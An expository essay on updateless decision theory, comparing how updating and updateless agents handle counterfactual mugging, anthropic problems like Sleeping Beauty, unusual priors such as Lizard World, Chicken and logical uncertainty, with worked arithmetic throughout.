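If the agent made no such commitment, that explanation doesn't apply. After tails, it has reason to commit to paying in future games, if it expects any, but not in this one. Committing to pay would have been good before the toss but isn't good now, because the two judgments use different probabilities. So it isn't always good to commit to what it would have been good to commit to earlier, though the principle that it is may sound like a tautology.

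Nesov's agent has met a predictor accurate enough for its earlier failure to commit to matter, even if, as supporters say, hardly any person has. Supporters could reply that the agent should act as though it had made the commitment. That is Meacham's rule, but it is again a claim about which act to perform, so the commitment reading no longer avoids the original dispute. Bermúdez (2010) identifies a similar problem for resolute choice, which looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. After the coin lands tails, an uncommitted agent can see why paying is better from the earlier perspective, but it has made no commitment that ties it to that perspective.

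### Four meanings of "rational"

Whether an updateless agent counts as rational depends partly on what "rational" means. By definition, the agent follows the policy that is best according to its prior, but that policy doesn't always prescribe the best act given its evidence.

An agent may also count as rational if it would have no reason to replace its own way of deciding. Meacham calls a decision rule *self-recommending* from a given set of probabilities and utilities if a follower of the rule would act in one of the ways the rule ranks highest. He sets aside agents that expect to forget things, change their tastes or fail to follow the rule, since any sensible rule might advise them to restrict their own future choices. Even then, EDT isn't self-recommending for an agent about to face the transparent boxes, and CDT isn't for Eve before Satan offers her the apple.

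An updateless agent has no reason to replace itself with a different agent if it judges possible replacements by its original prior. Any replacement would follow some policy, and the agent already follows the one with the highest policy value. The argument fails if someone rewards or punishes the agent for how it decides, or if the agent can't work out what its policies would lead to. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time and sketch results for several versions of UDT.

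The claim that updateless agents earn the most on average needs qualifying. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes a predictor who gives a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing to those who would take one. An updateless agent that expected to meet only this predictor would adopt a policy of taking both boxes, so this isn't a clear counterexample. A law that punished people for believing in functional decision theory would be a clear counterexample, because they couldn't avoid the punishment by acting differently.

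The same essay argues that EDT agents do better in the smoking lesion problem because they smoke less and so tend to be healthier. But suppose that smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and that half of all agents get cancer whatever they decide. EDT agents then average −5 and agents that smoke average −4. The EDT agents would do better only if they were less likely to have the lesion, which wouldn't be a benefit of their decisions.

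| Sense of "rational" | Does the updateless agent qualify? | On what assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best act given its evidence | Not always | It is certain to qualify if payoffs are separable and its policy doesn't affect the probabilities |
| Follows the best policy by its prior | Yes | It has a definite prior and can work out what each policy would lead to |
| Would not revise its own way of deciding | Yes | It judges revisions by the same prior, and payoffs depend on its policy, not on how it chose that policy |
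| Earns the highest average payoff | Sometimes | Its prior matches the true probabilities, payoffs depend only on its policy, and the average includes every branch |

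## Whether an updating agent can reach the same choices by doubting where it is

So far, Nesov's agent has been certain that the coin fell tails and that it is really standing in front of Omega. If it can doubt this, it may pay while still updating. Omega has to predict what the agent would do, and could do so by simulating the agent hearing the request for $100. A good enough simulation would have the same thoughts as the real agent, so an agent that hears the request can't tell whether it is real or simulated.

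### One simulation, then two

Suppose that Omega runs the simulation only if the coin lands heads, because only then does it need a forecast. The agent that hears the request is either the real one, after tails, or the simulated one, after heads, and it thinks these equally likely. The real agent loses $100 by paying. The simulated agent, by paying, causes Omega to give the real one $10,000. Paying is therefore worth

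½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950

more than refusing. This equals the policy value, but the halves are now the agent's probabilities at the moment of choice. A CDT agent would pay, and for an ordinary causal reason.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with the same argument for Newcomb's problem. An agent that gives itself an even chance of being the predictor's simulation should take one box. Doing so puts $1,000,000 in the box if the agent is the simulation and costs it $1,000 if it isn't, for an expected gain of $499,500.

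The argument needs the simulated agent to care about the real one's money, since a simulation that cared only about what it received itself would gain nothing by paying. It also needs the agent to doubt Omega's word, because the simulated agent hears that the coin fell tails when it actually fell heads. Nesov made Omega honest, so a critic can say that this changes the problem instead of solving it. (Demski's subjective-state calibration would require just this doubt.)

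A bigger difficulty is that this approach makes the agent's reason for paying depend on how the predictor works. The driver who predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay probably doesn't create anything that could wonder whether it is the hitchhiker. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction anyway, if all that matters is that the prediction matches what the agent does. That is easier to accept for a detailed simulation than for a driver's hunch.

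The number of simulations causes trouble too. Suppose that Omega asks for $101 on tails and pays only $100 on heads, and that on heads it runs two simulations. The policy of paying now loses 50 cents a game on average. But an agent that hears the request could be the real one or either simulation, so it puts the chance that it is simulated at 2/3 and calculates

2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = 33

It pays, and if it plays often enough it will lose any amount of money.

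The mistake is to credit each simulation with the whole $100. If Omega follows one of the two at random, each controls only $50 on average, so paying is worth (2 × 50 − 101)/3, or about −33 cents, and a CDT agent that knows this refuses. If Omega instead pays out only when both simulations pay, a CDT agent pays if it expects the other simulation to pay, because it then controls the whole $100, and refuses if it expects the other to refuse. An EDT agent cannot avoid crediting each simulation with the whole $100 under either rule, because it treats its own payment as evidence that the other simulation pays too.

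### Ten people and one donation

The same miscount can arise without a predictor, in a problem devised by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh. Ten people who want to raise money for a charity go into separate rooms, and a donor tosses a fair coin. The donor randomly picks one person to be a "decider" if the coin lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but not how many others there are, and each decider answers "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

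Beforehand, a policy of yea is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 1,000 = 550, so the ten should agree on nay. Then you learn that you are a decider. The chance of this was 0.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails, so you raise the probability of tails to 0.9. Yea now seems to be worth

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910

and you are tempted to say yea. Every other decider can do the same sum, and if they all act on it the charity loses $150 on average.

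The 0.9 probability of tails is correct. A private bet on tails at even money would be worth taking, because tails has come up nine times in ten when you are a decider. The mistake is to multiply that probability by the whole donation. Tails already has nine times the weight of heads because it makes nine deciders, so crediting yourself with the whole of a donation that the nine of you make together counts the number of deciders twice. Crediting each decider with an equal share corrects this.

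| Answer | Value before the news | After it, counting the whole donation | After it, counting one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | 550 | 910 | 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110 |
| Nay | 700 | 700 | 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140 |

There are five deciders on average, so each share is one fifth of the value calculated before the news, and the ranking stays the same.

But an EDT agent has a reason to count the whole donation. If the other deciders reason as it does, its yea is strong evidence that they all say yea. A CDT agent treats their answers as fixed. If it expects them to say nay, its yea is worth 10 and its nay is worth 700. If it expects them to say yea, its yea is worth 910 and its nay is worth 70. So either answer is stable once everyone expects it, and CDT alone doesn't determine which one the ten should settle on.

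*SUDT*, an online essay that sets out a simplified form of UDT, describes a version with higher stakes. A million people are in the rooms, and the coin lands heads only once in 1,000 tosses. On heads, Omega asks all of them to choose H or T, while on tails it asks one person at random. Humanity survives if everyone says H after heads, or if the one person says T after tails. Anyone Omega asks will now think heads about 1,000 times as likely as tails. If they all act on that belief and say H, humanity survives one time in 1,000, compared with 999 times in 1,000 if they all say T.

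The essay calls this the "probably counterfactual mugging". Nesov's agent pays for the sake of a branch that its observation rules out. Here the observation only makes the other branches very unlikely, and people should say T for the sake of those branches. The essay accepts the updated probabilities as beliefs about the coin and rejects only their use in calculating expected utility.

### A calculator that seems too reliable

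Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found the same double counting in a bet on arithmetic. In his example, you think a mathematical statement X is as likely to be true as false. A calculator that is wrong one time in 100 then gives the answer "true". Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If you are 99 per cent confident in X, the bet is worth $0.99 − $10 = −$9.01, so you should turn it down.

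Now suppose the universe is large enough to contain 100 copies of you, all with the same kind of calculator and the same offer, and you care about the total they win. The truth of X is the same for everyone, but the calculators fail independently.

| | Copies whose calculator reports "true" | Their total if they bet |
|---|---|---|
| X is true | 99 | +$99 |
| X is false | 1 | −$1,000 |

An EDT agent treats its choice as deciding what every copy with the same reading does, so it uses these totals. If it has also updated on the reading, it weights the rows at 0.99 and 0.01, calculates 98.01 − 10 = $88.01, and takes the bet. With the original weights of one half, it would calculate 49.5 − 500 = −$450.50 and turn the bet down.

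The updating agent has used the reading twice. It raised the probability of X because the reading is more likely if X is true, and for the same reason it then counted 99 times as many copies in the row where X is true. This turns odds of 99 to 1 into 9,801 to 1, so the agent bets as if it were 99.99 per cent sure of X.

Christiano drops the update but keeps the count of copies, which he thinks an EDT agent can't avoid if it cares about all of them. He concludes that such an agent should start from its prior and consider only what each act, by someone with its nature and observations, would be evidence for. Updating then describes what happens inside that calculation. If "belief" means the odds at which the agent will bet, the calculation produces the agent's beliefs rather than taking them as inputs.

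His argument depends on the assumption about caring, because an agent that cared only about its own winnings would use the $1 and the $1,000 and could update without harm.

### Why DiGiovanni's agent still updates

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) defends EDT agents that update on their own existence. The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, scientists put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, use a drug to erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. *Halfers* say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half, because she always knew that she would wake. *Thirders* say one third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. Thirders usually rely on the *self-indication assumption*, which raises the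 probability of a world in proportion to how many observers in it have your evidence.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs described a pair of bets that an EDT agent who is a thirder will accept even though together they guarantee a loss. The scientists offer one bet on Sunday and the other at every awakening. The table leaves out the few cents they add to make each bet attractive.

| | Heads | Tails |
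|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| The bet at each awakening | −$20 | +$5, twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

When Beauty wakes, she treats accepting the bet as evidence that she accepts it at both awakenings. She therefore values accepting at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, before counting the extra cents, which are enough to make her accept. A CDT agent with the same probabilities counts only the current bet, values it at −$3.33 and declines.

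DiGiovanni answers that Beauty loses only if she can't commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she will commit to taking only Sunday's bet. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is twice as likely as heads, and he sees no reason why she should then decide as if it were still Sunday. The arithmetic partly supports him. Once she has made Sunday's bet, declining the second would leave her with an expected 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 15 = −$5, which is no better than the certain loss, so by her own probabilities she isn't worse off for accepting. But on Sunday she would have paid to stop herself from accepting, just as the updating agent would pay for a device that makes it pay Omega.

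He also objects to choosing an update rule because of how it leads an agent to bet. The double counting appears only if the agent follows EDT and cares about its copies. Most people are unsure whether EDT or CDT is right, and it would be strange for their confidence that the coin fell tails to change with their opinion of EDT. He thinks the self-indication assumption, or a rule close to it, has independent support. You can ask how likely you were to exist in a given world, and which of its observers you were then likely to be, without considering any bet.

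Refusing to update doesn't protect every EDT agent either. In one of DiGiovanni's cases, ten people close their eyes and God tosses a coin. On heads, God puts a red jacket on one of them at random, and on tails, on all ten. Anyone in a red jacket may take a bet that, say, wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting is worth 0.05 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −25 cents to each person. But someone who sees they are wearing a red jacket and keeps the probability of heads at one half will value the bet at $2, unless they also count what the other nine would lose on tails. They may not count those losses if they are selfish or doubt that the others will choose as they do.

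An agent can therefore include the number of people or copies in a branch in its sum through its probabilities, or through the acts that it thinks go along with its own. To match the plan that was best beforehand, it should count that number exactly once.

| | Updates on the number | Doesn't update on it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the others' acts with its own | Twice (Beauty's bets, the calculator) | Once |
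| Counts only its own act | Once | Not at all (the red jackets) |

A reader of the essay raised a different worry, that agents able to rewrite themselves will mostly choose to stop updating, so if DiGiovanni is right, hardly anyone will be reasoning correctly. DiGiovanni agrees that an agent should rewrite itself in that way, using the probabilities it has at the time. But he says nobody bound him in advance, so he has no reason to copy agents whose earlier selves did bind them.

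### Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's rule

The table suggests that a CDT agent could always match the best plan if it assigned the right probabilities to the places it might be. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a result of this kind for problems in which everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this result extends to unreliable predictors, or to twins who are similar but not exact copies.

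In their setting, an agent chooses a policy, which assigns a probability to each act. The world also contains *dependants*, such as predictions or other people. Each dependant has a function that gives the probabilities of its acts for any policy the agent might choose. The policy's value in advance is its expected utility once every dependant has adjusted to it. This standard is evidential because it doesn't matter whether the policy causes the adjustment.

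The agent then treats itself as if it might be any of the dependants. It gives each one a weight, ρ, for how strongly that dependant responds to small changes in the policy, and sets

P(being dependant j in situation s) ∝ ρⱼ × the expected number of times s occurs

Cooper and colleagues call this rule Generalised Generalised Thirding. With exact copies, the weights can all be 1, and the rule gives the thirder's answer. The rule also specifies what the agent should think its act would do if it were a given dependant, and these supposed effects trade off against the weights. For example, suppose a Newcomb predictor is right 75 per cent of the time and an agent expects to take one box. In advance, that policy is worth $499,000 more than taking both. The three rows below are all legitimate ways for the agent to think about the prediction.

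| How the agent thinks of the prediction | Chance that it is the prediction | What one-boxing adds there | Overall advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor simulates it half the time and otherwise guesses | 1/3 | $1,000,000 | $332,667 |
| The predictor always simulates it, then misreads one result in four | 1/2 | $500,000 | $249,500 |
| No simulation, with a weight of 2/3 | 2/5 | $750,000 | $299,400 |

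The agent takes one box in every row, although its opinion about where it is ranges from 1/3 to 1/2.

A policy passes their test if a CDT agent with these probabilities, expecting to follow the policy everywhere else, has no reason to depart from it here. They prove that a policy passes exactly when shifting a little probability towards any act would not, to first order, increase the policy's value in advance. Every policy that is best in advance therefore passes, since otherwise a small shift would improve it.

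A policy that passes may not be the best one, because the rate is also zero at a local minimum and can be negative at a local maximum that isn't the highest. Both happen in the game with two simulations if Omega pays out only when both simulations pay. An agent that pays with probability p then has a policy value of 50p² − 50.5p. Never paying is best, at 0, and it passes. Always paying also passes, at −50 cents, and so does paying with probability 0.505, which is the worst policy, at −$12.75. In Cooper and colleagues' own example, a prisoner has a twin who must cooperate on two separate occasions for it to count. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 is best, but the worst probability, about 0.36, also passes.

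They extend the result to agents with several possible observations by applying the rule to each one separately, while holding fixed what the agent would do after the others. The best policy again always passes, but other policies may pass too, because the test changes only one answer at a time. Suppose Omega changes the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma by giving the $10,000 only to agents that would pay whichever way the coin lands. Paying in both cases still earns $9,900, and refusing in both earns nothing. Refusing in both also passes, because an agent that would refuse on tails gains nothing by paying on heads, and vice versa.

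Nesov's game has only one answer to choose, and its policy value rises steadily with the probability of paying, so only the policy of certainly paying passes. To reach this result, an agent that has heard the coin fell tails must still give an even chance to being Omega's forecast. Cooper and colleagues deliberately allow an agent to think it may be something whose observations differ from its own. Without this, they point out, a CDT agent would stop cooperating with its twin just because their shoes were different colours. But the hitchhiker, standing in town, must then suppose that she may be the driver's mental model of her. It is hard to see what reason she could have to believe this, other than that the belief would make her pay.

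The rule also needs each dependant to respond smoothly to the policy, so it doesn't cover a predictor who rewards only agents that are absolutely certain to pay. The paper proves that when responses can jump, no rule of this general kind always works. There is a problem whose only best policy fails under every rule that gives some probability to being an exact copy of the agent whenever that copy might exist, and no probability to being in situations that can't arise.

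### How much of the dispute is about belief

An agent's choices don't reveal which probabilities it used. Armstrong (2017) observes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that a halfer who uses EDT generally makes the same choices as a thirder who uses CDT. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin fell tails. A thirder who considers one ticket at a time will pay up to 67 cents. A halfer who cares about her total winnings and expects to buy at both awakenings will pay the same, because she compares two gains on tails with one loss on heads. If she cared about her average result per awakening instead, she would pay only 50 cents. Armstrong therefore works out what Beauty should do from the probability of the coin, her values and the links between her choices, without saying what she should believe when she wakes.

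In Psy-Kosh's problem, too, people can agree that tails has a probability of 0.9 and still disagree about whether to say "yea", because they differ on how to use that probability.

For Nesov's agent, the answer depends on how Omega predicts its choice. If Omega simulates people, a thoughtful updating agent should be unsure whether it is real or simulated, and it may pay for the same reason as an updateless one, the expected gain of $4,950. A disagreement about paying would then rest on different beliefs about an ordinary matter of fact, which learning more about Omega could settle. If Omega uses a brain scan or a shrewd guess, and the agent is sure it is not a simulation, it refuses to pay, and again differs from the updateless agent only about what to do.

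## Which prior, and how an updateless agent can learn

Even an updateless agent that is certain it isn't a simulation may refuse to pay Omega. Its choice depends on every possibility in its prior where paying would affect the outcome, and so far the prior has contained only one coin and one predictor.

### A second predictor who rewards refusal

A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented another predictor, No-mega, who asks for nothing. No-mega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have refused to pay Omega on tails. The agent holds a box labeled with a number p. When the agent opens the box, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses its coin and proceeds as before.

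A policy of paying earns money only if Omega comes out, and a policy of refusing earns money only if No-mega does:

paying: (1 − p) × 4,950

refusing: p × 10,000

Refusing is better if p is above 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33.

| Chance of No-mega | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3,960 | 2,000 |
| 0.4 | 2,970 | 4,000 |

Suppose the number on the box is 0.4. Omega comes out, the coin lands tails, and Omega asks for $100. Some readers argued that the agent should now forget about No-mega, since it is plainly dealing with Omega. But the agent ruled out No-mega the same way it ruled out heads, by seeing something else happen. If it revises both probabilities, it is an ordinary updating agent and refuses. If it sets p to 0 but leaves heads at one half, it pays, and No-mega will have foreseen that. Agents that revise only p average $2,970 per box, while agents that revise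 nothing refuse and average $4,000.

A less likely predictor could have the same effect by offering more. If No-mega paid a billion dollars, a chance of about 1 in 200,000 would be enough to make refusing the better policy. One reader suggested that a third predictor, who rewards people for being willing to pay Omega, is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out. They cancel if the prior gives them equal weight and they offer equal rewards, but UDT doesn't require a prior to weight them equally. Anyone who says that an updateless agent pays Omega is assuming that its prior contains nothing else that would change the answer.

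### Responding to evidence with fixed weights

An updateless agent can respond to evidence without changing any of these weights, as Dai's algorithm did when it predicted the colours of balls from an urn. Demski gives a more ambitious example in *Geometric UDT* (2025). People are about to build an extremely powerful AI. They don't know whether they really value puppies or rainbows, and they think the two equally likely. The AI will be able to tell which it is within seconds of being switched on. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make.

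| Policy | Value if people care only about the world they are in | Value if they care equally about the other possible world |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

With the values in the first column, the best policy is to find out what people value and make that. The AI still gives each possibility a weight of one half, but its behavior is learning in the ordinary sense.

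In the second column, people who value rainbows also want rainbows in the world where people value puppies, and vice versa. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours". Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × (100 + 100), and the AI makes them even after it learns that people want puppies.

Demski doesn't think we can dismiss such values as nonsense. Someone who cares about what happens inside a detailed simulation of another world, or about certain mathematical structures, already has values of this kind. The AI learns in the first case but not in the second because only the first is separable.

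### Worlds that reward ignoring the evidence

The same failure can occur when an agent's values are ordinary. In a 2024 essay, Demski imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward any agent that would behave on Earth as an updating agent does. Suppose the agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1 per cent and the reward is $1,000,000. If the agent meets Omega once on Earth, paying is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000, so the agent refuses.

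This agent may have lived on Earth for forty years and know that there are no lizards. But when it calculates the value of a policy, it still gives Lizard World a weight of 1 per cent, and nothing it sees on Earth can lower that weight.

A designer can't easily leave out every such world, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar surroundings. The best-known example, from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate. A reader objected that these would include worlds that punish whatever the lizards reward. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem, but he doesn't expect the odd worlds to cancel exactly. He still thinks that an updateless agent with such a prior would often act for the sake of possibilities that its evidence rules out.

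He had opened his essay with a gentler case. Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because the same coin toss came up tails. On heads, it would have paid $10,000 every week. Over fifty years, or 2,600 visits, a policy of paying costs $260,000 on tails and brings in $26 million on heads, so an updateless agent keeps paying. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week. Several readers didn't, and one pointed out that this is a single large payment in instalments. That is correct if money has the same value throughout, and Demski later agreed that Lizard World makes the point better.

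A bad prior can also cause trouble for an ordinary Bayesian. One reader imagined an agent that starts out fairly confident in a God who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples. The agent will avoid apples all its life, because nothing it sees before it dies counts against this belief. Demski accepts the example but thinks UDT has a worse problem, and he seems to be right. The updating agent is stuck only with hypotheses that fit everything it has seen, because a hypothesis loses influence when it makes false predictions.

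For example, suppose the true hypothesis starts at odds of 999 to 1 against, and each observation is twice as likely if it is true as if it is false. After twenty observations, the odds are about 1,050 to 1 in its favour. This is a simple case of a general guarantee that *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) discusses: a Bayesian whose prior includes the true hypothesis will come to make the same predictions as that hypothesis. An updateless agent can draw the same conclusion about which world it is in. But if the false hypothesis describes a world that rewards the agent for what it does in this one, the agent still uses the original odds of 999 to 1 when it chooses what to do.

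A prior that gave very little weight to gods and lizards would help both agents, but only the updating agent can recover from a poor prior.

### Chicken, and whether information can do harm

Yudkowsky was answering the sceptic Martín Soto when he wrote that an updateless agent need never remain ignorant. Soto thinks relying on a prior is most dangerous when several agents interact. He illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose each driver loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 by swerving while the other goes straight, and loses nothing by going straight while the other swerves.

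A driver who watches the other driver and then makes the best response never crashes. But anyone who can foresee this will drive straight at her, and she will have to swerve. If she instead commits to going straight whatever happens, nobody can exploit her this way, though she will crash into anyone who has made the same commitment. Soto concludes that an agent must trade its ability to respond to what it learns against its protection from people who foresee the response.

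Whether the driver should commit to going straight or always be ready to swerve depends on her prior. If she thinks the other driver will go straight regardless with probability c, she expects to lose 10c by committing and 1 by always being ready to swerve, so she should commit if c is below 0.1. If both drivers start with c at 0.05, each commits, expecting to lose 0.5, and they both lose 10.

Yudkowsky replied that information should never harm a rational agent, unless some perverse party accepts a loss to punish it for having learned something. He thinks an updateless agent is safe because learning something can't put it in conflict with its earlier self or its counterparts in other branches. Soto objects that such an agent has to decide, using only its prior, which facts its actions should depend on, and that agents with different priors will decide differently.

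Yudkowsky's claim holds if the agent measures harm by its prior, because an agent that can respond to a fact can also choose a policy that ignores it. But the two drivers also did as well as they could by that measure.

One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise in which a driver faced with a bully goes straight just often enough that the bully would have done better to take turns swerving. Taking turns would lose each driver 0.5 on average. If the driver goes straight 6 per cent of the time, the bully loses 0.6 on average, and the driver's own average loss rises from 1 to 1.54. Soto doubts that this solves much of the problem, since the other driver may have a different idea of a fair outcome and punish her for hers.

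### A mugging decided by a digit of pi

Omega could use a fact of mathematics instead of a coin. Suppose it asks the agent for $100 because the trillionth digit of pi is odd, and would have given the agent $10,000 if the digit had been even, but only if the agent would pay when it was odd. Someone who has never worked out the digit might give odd and even a probability of one half each, and an updateless agent with that prior pays.

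Some people who would pay after a coin toss hesitate here, because an odd digit could not have been even. This difference is smaller than it looks, since Nesov's coin was also bound to land tails. A more serious problem is that the agent needs some arithmetic in its prior to calculate the value of a policy, but if its prior contains all of arithmetic, it already knows the digit.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* discusses how much information the prior may include when a mugging depends on whether some large number is prime. In an example with invented figures, Omega asks for $100 because a certain 100-digit number isn't prime, and would have given $10,000 if it were. As with the biased coin, paying is the better policy if the prior gives the number more than a 1 in 101 chance of being prime.

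| What the prior takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 2 | Pay |
| It has 100 digits | About 1 in 230 | Refuse |
| It is also odd | About 1 in 115 | Refuse |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | About 1 in 77 | Pay |
| The result of a full test | 0 | Refuse |

All of these lines are correct, given what they take into account, and UDT doesn't specify which one to use. Letting the agent think for a fixed time before it chooses a policy only replaces this problem with that of choosing how long. If the agent stops too early, it may choose a terrible policy, and if it thinks for too long, it will find the answer before it chooses.

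A reader of the essay gave an extreme example of this, in which Omega would have paid if the second prime number were 4. It seems absurd to pay because of that possibility. The reader suggested looking at how Omega picks its statements. If it is equally likely to pick true and false ones, paying every time may be profitable as a general policy, even though some of the statements are ridiculous. If it searches for false statements that sound plausible, the agent should refuse every time.

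Another reader modelled the agent and Omega as programs that look for proofs. The agent can find only short proofs, Omega can find longer ones, and a proof that settles the mathematical question is longer still. The agent pays because it can prove what follows from paying but not what follows from refusing, which is a poor reason. It can't prove the second because it can't rule out that the question is easy. The essay's author replied that an agent might learn from experience which questions are hard, without a proof.

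One of Soto's readers proposed that an agent update on calculations but stay updateless about observations, accepting that such an agent would lose some muggings based on mathematics. Soto isn't sure there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. He also worries that other agents might not respect such a line, and might gain an advantage by committing before doing the calculations.

### Gains in every branch and gains in some

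*Two Types of Updatelessness* separates problems where these questions about the prior matter a great deal from problems where they hardly matter. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out her prediction before it chooses. Once it knows the prediction, it sees that taking both boxes will gain an extra $1,000. The predictor can foresee this, so she leaves the closed box empty. If the agent had settled on taking one box without using her prediction, it would have received $1 million.

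The essay calls this kind of case *all-upside*, because the agent that chooses updatelessly is the one that benefits. Nesov's game is *mixed-upside*, because the agent that pays gains nothing and the benefit goes to a version of itself that it knows doesn't exist. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is also all-upside, because an agent that pays on both sides gains money however the coin lands.

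A commenter objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both types of case, and that in Agent Simulates Predictor the agent's choice determines which self exists. The essay's author largely agreed, but pointed out that a mixed-upside choice is a gamble, whereas an all-upside choice replaces a worse world with a better one whatever the probabilities.

The essay therefore suggests using a method with firm guarantees for the all-upside cases and a looser method for the rest. This would explain why people often accept updatelessness when it helps the agent using it but doubt it when it doesn't. More than a year later, the author reported that the distinction hadn't yet led to a solution to either part of the problem.

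### Possibilities that the prior never contained

An agent may also encounter a possibility it never considered. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed *open-minded updatelessness* for this case on LessWrong in 2023. When an agent thinks of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at the outset had it been aware of that possibility. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

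The example is a game of Chicken with the same payoffs as above. Alice believes that the other driver can predict her perfectly and will swerve if he foresees that she would never give way, so her best policy is always to go straight. Then she sees him driving straight at her, which was impossible under her prior, and it occurs to her that he may be a crazy driver who never swerves.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores this thought and keeps going. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have given to crazy drivers at the start. If that probability is one half, always going straight has an expected loss of 5 and being ready to swerve has a loss of 1, so Alice swerves. She would stay on course if the probability were below 0.1. She doesn't conditionalise on what she has just seen, because doing so while still intending to go straight would make her certain that he is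 crazy.

As a result, Alice can be exploited. A sane driver who foresees this will drive straight at her to make her think of crazy drivers. She then loses 1, while a closed-minded agent would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues prove that no agent can always follow the policy that its revised prior ranks best and also be safe from this kind of manipulation. They choose to follow the best policy, and accept that Alice will sometimes lose to a sane driver.

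In the discussion on LessWrong, the people who made the proposal agree that Alice should include an entry for "something I haven't thought of" in her original prior, and that it might save her from some bad commitments. But she would still have to decide what to do once she thought of crazy drivers in particular.

With this repair, the agent is time-inconsistent only when it becomes aware of something new. Otherwise it keeps to its plan, however surprising the news. But the repair doesn't help with Lizard World, which was in the prior all along. Macé and colleagues also consider letting an agent revise its prior when it finds better principles for setting one. The agent could then decide that 1 per cent was too high a probability for Lizard World, but it might abandon a plan each time its principles improved. An agent that adds hypotheses along the way can also lose the guarantee of converging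 on the truth, as Sterkenburg and de Heide show.

### Demski's learning condition

Demski's 2024 essay asks what it would mean for an updateless agent to learn. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₙ be that prior after conditionalising on everything the agent has observed by step n. Demski's condition for learning is that, for every n, there is a time after which the agent always makes the choices that UDT would recommend with Pₙ as the prior.

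This includes P₀, so the agent must eventually satisfy its original prior and all the later ones at once. It can do so only if the same acts eventually are best under all of them, as happens when Omega tosses a new coin every week. Each Pₙ includes the results of only the first n observations, so it still gives later coins an even chance of heads. An agent that always pays meets the condition, but an updating agent doesn't, because it always refuses.

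If Omega keeps using the same coin, no agent can meet the condition, because paying every week forever is optimal under P₀, while refusing is optimal under every prior that includes the coin's result. The same conflict arises in Lizard World if the lizards' reward depends on how the agent acts on Earth for the rest of time.

The condition is therefore mainly a restriction on priors. An updateless agent that satisfies it stays time-consistent, except perhaps in some early choices, but its prior must exclude worlds where one branch keeps depending on another without limit. Demski imagines a critic who asks why reality should respect that limit and says that, if it doesn't, Demski is advising agents to be deluded. He compares the restriction to a common assumption in research on learning by trial and error, that no single mistake is fatal. The assumption isn't strictly true, but researchers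 can't prove much about learning without it. Nobody knows yet whether a prior broad enough for general use could satisfy the condition.

He also describes a weaker principle, *eventual learning*, that changes the agent instead of the prior. At each step the agent uses a prior that includes its older observations but not its recent ones, and the cut-off keeps moving forward. If the cut-off at step t is the square root of t, a coin that lands tails at step 10 enters the agent's prior at step 100. Until then the agent pays whenever Omega asks about that coin. Afterwards it refuses, though it still pays for recent tosses.

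This agent gives up more, because before the toss it can foresee that it will stop paying at step 100, and by its own standards it should bind itself to continue. A defender of UDT will say that this shows why any such compromise is unstable. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would keep their own decision rule either, and that an agent with a broad prior might well see the problem with lizards and rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues have since sketched some results of that kind, which depend on assumptions. One reader argued that a person's choice of how to program an AI is evidence mostly about what other people do, while the AI's own choice a thousand years later is evidence about what other AIs do. An updateless agent that counts such evidence might then prefer to bind its later self.

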